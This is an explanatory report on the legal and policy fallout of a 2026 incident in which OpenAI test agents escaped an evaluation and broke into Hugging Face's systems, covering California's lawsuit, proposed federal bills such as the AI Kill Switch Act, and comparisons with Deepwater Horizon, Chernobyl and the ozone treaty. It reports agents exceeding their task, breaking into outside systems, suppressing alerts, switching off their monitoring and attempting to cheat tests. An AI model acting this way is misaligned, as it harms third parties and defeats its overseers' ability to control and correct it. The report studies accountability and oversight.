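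In September 2014, after a trial without a jury, Judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent, and Transocean and Halliburton negligent, in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. One of the main mistakes happened on the day of the explosion, when a pressure test showed that the cement had not sealed the well. BP's and Transocean's staff on the rig explained the readings away and carried on.

The finding that BP was grossly negligent raised the maximum federal penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel of oil spilled. Judge Barbier later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, so BP's maximum penalty was about $13.7 billion instead of $3.5 billion. BP eventually agreed to pay $5.5 billion, as part of a settlement of about $20 billion with the federal government and five states.

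BP had promised in its contracts to cover claims against the other two companies for pollution from the well, so the percentages did not determine who finally paid. Barbier had ruled in 2012 that BP must keep this promise to Transocean even if Transocean was found grossly negligent. The promise covered compensation but not punitive damages or federal penalties, and Transocean itself paid $1.4 billion to settle civil and criminal charges.

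BP also pleaded guilty to felony charges over the 11 deaths. Prosecutors charged two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. One of the two pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence, a jury acquitted the other, and nobody went to prison.

### What made responsibility stick

A court ruled on the companies' fault in the Deepwater Horizon case but not in the Uber case, and the number of parties cannot explain the difference, because Deepwater Horizon involved at least as many. The law on oil spills already specified who had to pay, while Arizona had no similar rule for test cars. The spill also harmed hundreds of thousands of people and several state governments, so BP could not end the matter by settling quickly with one family. The federal government had the money for years of litigation, and BP had the money to pay if it lost.

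The two cases are more alike in how they treated individuals. Everyone prosecutors charged over the deaths had been at the scene, and none was a senior manager. But prosecutors charged BP as well as its supervisors, while Vasquez was the only defendant in her case.

Barbier's ruling came almost four and a half years after the explosion. If a court took as long to rule on the Hugging Face breach, its decision would come at the end of 2030. That would be slow for the AI industry, since ChatGPT did not exist four and a half years before the breach.

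### What the parties to the breach said

OpenAI had no contractor to blame for the Hugging Face breach. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reference to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both statements are accurate, but the second draws attention away from the people at OpenAI who decided how to run the test.

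Few people have blamed Hugging Face, although the agents used a flaw in its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said on television on 2 August that the attack "felt very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that one of Hugging Face's founders believed there was no malicious intent behind the attack. A lack of malice does not excuse carelessness, but it makes a criminal case much harder.

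Outside investigators gave an account of why the agents attacked, but they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI to explain why its staff failed to stop the agents. Government investigators can fill that gap with subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI at the start of August and told it to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such letters are meant to keep companies from destroying evidence. Halliburton pleaded guilty in 2013 to destroying computer simulations that it had run after the oil spill to study its cement work.

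The attorneys general were less careful about the facts. The agents had escaped from an internal test, but *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of having "released" an experimental model. The difference could matter in court because laws about defective products generally cover those that a company has sold or distributed.

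In September, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. By the end of September, a nonprofit had also sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks, a case covered in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

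According to The Vanguard USA (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. Bonta is a Democrat, while Hawley and the fifteen attorneys general are Republicans, so officials from both parties sought to hold OpenAI responsible.

California also had a financial reason to leave the company alone. AI companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Arizona's governor had welcomed Uber's test cars "with open arms" in 2016, and Arizona's transport department later supervised them too little. California sued despite its dependence on AI, but only after the breach.

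### California's complaint

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had told the public that it kept such tests under strict control. The state alleges that in the weeks before the breach, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

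California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is unfair competition, which under state law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

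Besides the Hugging Face breach, the complaint mentions attacks on software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the breach. If the allegation is right, the breach was not the first time OpenAI's agents had got into an outside organisation's data.

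According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR. Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control reported by the company, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. One incident could be an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website or a group of 700 breaking into a company. OpenAI has not given the state detailed answers about these incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many were serious.

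California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI describes its response to the breach as "extensive and transparent". It has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. These steps do not answer the accusation, because a company could take all of them and still withhold its most damaging documents.

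The state's complaint is one-sided in places. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but OpenAI's account says an alarm on its own network also contributed to the discovery. The complaint also treats OpenAI's long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks as a sign that it should have foreseen this one. General warnings about what criminals might do with AI are weak evidence of that. The fact that OpenAI's staff saw agents getting online in May and June is much stronger evidence.

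### What the state could win

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add up to 100 more. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, and avoiding it would not justify paying for the computing power the new monitoring uses.

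But a court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of surgical mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted misleading communications and found about 240,000 violations. If a court used a similar method for OpenAI's statements about safety, the claim that it misled people could cost OpenAI far more than the incidents themselves.

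California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments. Such an order would require these precautions directly, rather than rely on penalties large enough to deter carelessness. But it would bind only OpenAI, so rivals could still save money by not monitoring their models, unless they feared a similar suit.

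Courts have disagreed about what public nuisance law covers. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three manufacturers had to help pay for removing lead paint from old homes, although other companies had sold such paint too. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over the opioid crisis, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a legal product. That reasoning applies less well to California's case against OpenAI, which is partly about conduct during tests, but a judge may still doubt that a risk of future break-ins is a nuisance.

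No court has ruled on any of the allegations. The latest public step was a newsletter on 22 November in which Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### A problem that every laboratory has

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI is largely right that major labs share the hazard, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also carried out break-ins. The Vanguard USA also reports that, according to the AI company Cohere, a model from China's Alibaba tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

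The state is suing OpenAI over its own safeguards. Other companies' incidents do not explain why OpenAI did not turn on monitoring that it already used elsewhere, or why its staff let an earlier run continue after an alarm in June. OpenAI has also conceded that it could have done more, by estimating that its current monitoring would have caught the agents in time.

The reply may even help the state, because if every major laboratory knew that agents could escape, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape. The company can respond that Anthropic found its own break-ins only afterwards. That is a fair point about what the industry knew in July, but it doesn't address what OpenAI's staff had seen on their own network since May.

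Showing that its rivals were just as careless might not fully excuse OpenAI, because American courts have long been reluctant to accept common practice as a complete defense. In 1928 two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so they missed the forecasts that would have sent them to port. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but an appeals court held in 1932 that the tugs should have had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case, and California's two claims have different rules, but the reasoning applies to AI companies whose rivals also test agents without monitoring them.

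OpenAI has a better argument about fairness. If several companies did the same thing and only one is held responsible, the others gain an advantage, and the company that disclosed the most may feel punished for honesty. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If he finds similar failings there and does nothing, OpenAI's complaint of unfair treatment will be stronger, but that would be a reason to sue Anthropic too rather than to excuse OpenAI.

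Many of the state's allegations come from what OpenAI chose to publish. In October, for example, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and switch off their monitoring. The state repeated this in its complaint, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Lawyers at other companies will have noticed that such disclosures can be used in court. The ban on using the transport board's reports in damages suits avoids some of this problem, since people can help investigators without claimants using the resulting report against them. But if companies could protect every admission in this way, a state would find it much harder to hold them responsible.

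### Liability for an agent's actions

In September, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs reported. Courts have indeed not resolved it. An AI developer also has an interest in saying so, because legal uncertainty gives victims a reason to settle for less. But the uncertainty is also a risk for a company that might have to compensate people for its agents' actions.

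Much of the uncertainty is about intent. The federal law against computer intrusion applies mainly to someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission. The written reasoning of the agents at Hugging Face suggests that they knew they were outside their task, but a court cannot convict a model. OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack. Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under that law, and this is probably part of the answer.

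California's suit mostly avoids the problem of proving what an agent wanted. The state can instead try to show that people at OpenAI ran dangerous tests without safeguards and misled the public about them. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The complaint also attributes the attack to the company, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". This wording may matter if the case reaches a jury, since people in Carro and Lagnado's experiments readily blamed an AI.

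It is less clear which people at OpenAI should answer for those decisions. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users before California sued. One of them, Florida, wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office blames the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". California blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but it has not named any individual so far. Both states treat racing as part of the wrong, so a developer that said it had hurried because its rivals did would be supporting the case against it.

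One claim in California's suit could still bring back the question of intent. The state alleges that OpenAI broke the law by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. If that claim rests on computer intrusion laws, the court may have to decide whether an agent's deliberate act counts as the act of the company that built and ran it.

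## What laws and institutions incidents leave behind

California's lawsuit can at most bind OpenAI. Changing how its rivals test AI agents requires legislators to pass a law or the industry to build an institution that companies can't easily ignore. Incidents have led to both. Governments adopted two treaties five months after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on advanced AI, but Congress had passed neither by early December 2026.

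### How an event becomes a rule

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policy-making as three mostly independent streams. The first is problems that officials think they should address. The second is proposals, which specialists may work on for years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. It closes when attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough.

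An incident mostly changes which problems legislators pay attention to. They rarely have time to invent a remedy before the chance to pass a law is gone, so they tend to adopt one that already exists. Oil companies and environmental groups, for example, had argued about double hulls for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

Thomas Birkland, who developed the theory of focusing events in the 1990s, compared how Congress responded to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Officials and the public learn of such events at about the same time, so groups that favour the existing rules cannot hide the problem. But advocates have to be organised to make use of the event. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers had proposals ready for safer buildings. After hurricanes, there was no comparable group of advocates, and Congress talked mostly about disaster relief.

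Three conditions look especially important for an AI incident to lead to new laws or institutions. First, people must attribute the harm to AI, which can be hard. If someone used a chatbot to help make a virus, the link might come out only if the company had kept the conversations, recognised them and told the authorities. Second, there must be a backlash in which people want limits on AI development rather than more AI. A cyberattack on a power grid could instead lead to a rush to buy AI defences. Third, a workable response with influential supporters must already be available. The event also has to come early enough for the response to matter, and it has to surprise people who were not worried before.

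The Hugging Face breach met some of these conditions. Nobody disputed that AI was responsible once OpenAI had come forward, and several bills were ready or nearly ready. The backlash was mixed, since Nvidia and others used the breach to argue for wider access to AI.

Chatham House, a British research institute, looked for similar conditions in the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concluded that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create them from nothing. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no international body was responsible for responding. COVID-19 did far more damage,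 yet governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines. Chatham House chose only three cases and knew how each had turned out, so the conditions are more useful as a checklist than for predicting the effects of the next crisis.

### Preparing for a warning shot, or counting on one

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to act only after an event that is frightening but survivable. Some of them want to prepare by setting up ways to detect such an event and drafting laws in advance. They would also decide beforehand who will brief officials in the first three days, because the first plausible explanation of an event often sticks.

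Others think this gives too much weight to an event that may never come in a useful form. A disaster could arrive without a smaller one before it, or small failures could become common enough that people get used to them. Even when an incident does occur, its cause may not be obvious. Suppose an AI agent causes payments to fail at several banks over a month. One bank blames a software update, another blames a supplier, and a third suspects fraud. By the time investigators find the common cause, most people will have settled on another explanation or lost interest. People who had already heard why such agents might be dangerous would be more likely to see the connection. Some who oppose waiting for an incident also find it callous to hope for a disaster, and would rather persuade people with existing evidence.

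The two sides agree that somebody should explain the danger and draft the laws before an incident, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Someone who expects a policy window may hold back ambitious proposals and avoid calling every minor incident a crisis, so that officials will listen when a serious incident happens. Someone who doubts that a window will open, or that it will open in time, should ask for strong rules now.

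Governments have sometimes regulated AI without a disaster. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, before any incident as prominent as the Hugging Face breach. But those laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They do not limit what a company may build, and many people think that kind of limit will require a warning shot.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

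After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission, which reported in seven months. It found fault with the plant's owner, the training of its operators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The NRC then tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning.

In December 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, visit and rate each plant. Chief executives learn the ratings in front of their peers, and the industry's jointly owned insurer takes them into account. INPO does not publish the ratings, which makes plant staff more willing to speak openly but leaves the public unable to check them.

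The companies paid for inspections of one another's plants because an accident at one could close the others or cost their owners money. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had other reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for changes. Federal law also makes every reactor's owner contribute to compensation if an accident at another reactor costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

Pressure from other companies had limits. INPO spent years urging Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing report, and the chairman and president left within about a year of the shutdown. INPO had the expertise to see the problem, but was much more persuasive after the regulator closed the plant.

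AI developers have less reason to police one another than American nuclear utilities did in 1979. Most of those utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share safety information without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and one may gain when the other has an accident. They would be more like the utilities if a serious failure at one developer led the government to halt similar work at all of them. A credible threat of this might do more to create an AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) than another appeal to cooperate.

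### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Three Mile Island accident produced no treaty, since almost all its effects were in the United States. But it led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, to do more work on accidents. By early 1985 the agency had published voluntary guidelines on how countries should warn and help one another.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radiation from the accident. On 26 September governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a country to give prompt notice of a nuclear accident that could affect another country, and the other sets out how countries ask for help and provide it.

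The IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union and its Cold War rivals were already members, its staff had both legal and technical expertise, and the earlier guidelines gave negotiators something to start from. The conventions also required relatively little, and neither obliged anyone to make a reactor safer. A convention on the safety of reactors followed only in 1994. It requires governments to review one another's reports but contains no penalties.

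The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl. The IAEA already existed to organise a response, but the action plan its members adopted six months later was voluntary. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention to strengthen the requirements for existing reactors. The United States, Russia and other countries objected, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

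The difference may be partly due to cost. After Chernobyl, governments could cheaply take on duties to notify and help one another. By 2011 they already had those duties, and the remaining proposals would have cost the owners of old reactors a lot of money. Fukushima had larger effects inside some countries. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants.

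An agreement requiring governments to warn one another about escaped AI agents would resemble the 1986 conventions, and the incident channel between the United States and China is a small step towards such an agreement. An agreement to limit the training of powerful models would be more like the Swiss proposal, since the countries with the most powerful models would have to give up the most.

### The ozone hole

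In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers opposed wider limits. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation and gave them a procedure for adding binding limits later.

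Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and scheduled regular reviews so that governments could tighten the limits as they learned more. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs. Every country has since joined, and the world has stopped using about 98 per cent of the substances the treaty controls.

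It is hard to say how much of this the ozone hole caused. Negotiations had begun before anyone knew about the hole, and governments signed the protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused it. The hole probably made delay harder to defend. The treaty also suited the largest CFC manufacturer, DuPont, which had dropped its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it in 1986. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so they would sell only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

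Advocates of AI rules can copy the design of the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, as a few companies now build the most advanced AI. A weak first agreement with scheduled reviews is also easier to reach than a strong one. But refrigerators work about as well with gases other than CFCs, while no company can yet offer governments a substitute that has all the benefits of powerful AI and none of the danger. Limiting AI would therefore require governments to give up something they want.

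### Rules that came before the breach

Some of the rules in force or about to take effect in December 2026 predate the breach, though they look like responses to it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois was working on a similar bill, SB 315, and IAPP's *A view from DC*, published in early June 2026, described independent audits as the main feature that set it apart.

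California enacted more AI laws in September 2026, two months after the breach. The breach is unlikely to have prompted these bills, because legislators had to introduce them by February. It could still have changed a bill's text or helped it pass, since legislators had until the end of August to finish work on them.

Federal proposals were older too. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad federal law. Preemption means that federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in 2025 to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

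Proposals were more common than the political support needed to pass them. In February, Utah legislators were considering HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved it without opposition. The Trump administration then wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

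### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill had been drafted before news of the breach became public (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It would cover any company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down, and would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order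 a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

Four kinds of event count as an incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
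- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The breach fits the last description well, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. But an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

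A government lawyer could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode took place during an evaluation. A court might accept either argument.

The requirement that a company offer the system to others may also exclude most of the agents in the attack, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in 2026. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, GPT-5.6 Sol could not have earned any revenue in the previous calendar year, and every new flagship would be exempt until at least the following January. If the test covers all of a company's large models together, OpenAI easily meets it.

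The department could correct some of this without returning to Congress, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The bill has no similar requirement for the definition of an incident, so the exclusion of tests would be harder to fix.

Even a bill that clearly covered the breach might not have stopped it. OpenAI could already halt its agents, and its staff had decided in June that a similar run did not need to be stopped. In July, most of the attack was over before the company knew about it. A shutdown order helps only if somebody notices the danger in time, and the draft bill does not require the monitoring that OpenAI had left off.

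Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, made a similar point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubted that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyberattack, and thought companies might do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. The magazine reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", but the draft's date is evidence against that description. Thierer also said that the system did what it had been directed to do, which leaves out that many of the agents recognised the attack was outside their task.

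By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted the House to pass it before the end of the session. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act and the states

On the same day as the Kill Switch Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which grew out of their June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees. The bill would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent audits.

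It would also give the secretary of commerce a broader emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or "internal use" of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would cover an unreleased research model like the one in the breach. But the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and might have struggled to show that agents trying to cheat on a test posed such a risk. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

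The two bills may also conflict. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the Commerce Department's power as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the Commerce Department could issue it.

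Most of the argument over the FRONTIER Act has been about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would make the federal rules a ceiling. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make them a floor. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, a ceiling would cancel the state's deadline. A floor would keep it and override only weaker state rules.

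Technology companies prefer a single national rule because it is cheaper to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, by CCIA's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimates that preempting state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A federal minimum standard would do little for these companies, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

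Supporters of state laws point out that the states acted while Congress did not. Fiefia was among 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing the earlier draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze from another bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can override state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If so, companies that want one national rule need a federal law, which gives supporters of stricter rules bargaining power.

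The breach strengthened the case for state laws because California could investigate and sue OpenAI while federal legislators were still arguing. But a state may lack the expertise to judge an AI developer's safeguards, and national law is a natural way to regulate a technology that companies run worldwide. A federal floor would set minimum rules for the whole country and let states add stricter ones.

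Obernolte had not agreed to the revision by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. She had not yet published the full text.

### An accord and an election

In mid-September, seven weeks before the election, Republican leaders showed little interest in a new law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police", and President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to advance.

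Hawley and Blumenthal pushed for a vote on their 2025 bill, writing to congressional leaders that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the new interest also followed public warnings a week earlier by current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The breach alone had not brought the older bills to a vote in the seven weeks before those warnings.

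On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that it is voluntary. INPO was also voluntary at first, but a nuclear company that ignored it faced higher insurance costs and a regulator that could close its plant. An AI company that ignored its auditors would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

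The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters (56 per cent, according to Crowell & Moring) said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

The poll is weak evidence that voters were thinking about escaped agents, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of how much electricity and water the centres use. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. In a more relevant September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though this could also reflect worries about jobs or misinformation.

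The new majorities will not be enough to pass a law that Trump opposes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have.

| Measure | Where it began | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
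| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Introduced in 2025 | Sponsors were still seeking a vote in mid-September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July 2026 | In committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026 draft | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | Not passed |
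| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. Other bills more directly address the kind of harm Hugging Face suffered. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed letting victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers, and Trahan has a similar bill. These bills would settle part of the liability question that existing law leaves open.

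The AI measure with the best prospects in December was a restriction on exports of AI chips, which was unrelated to the breach. A scandal in November over Nvidia's links to China had renewed interest in the idea. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding such restrictions to the annual defence bill. Several drafts already existed, and the bill gave Congress a convenient way to pass them. Kingdon's theory fits this case well. The case also shows how quickly one AI problem can draw attention from another, since chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China rather than to control American agents.

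### What can be ready before the next incident

A reporting rule is useful only if it covers the early signs of trouble. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the alarm had counted as a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the break-in.

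Under existing laws, it probably would not have counted. California's SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The law might not have required OpenAI to report even the breach itself.

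In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and applied them to ten cases, including cyber espionage, deepfakes and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Under these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response.

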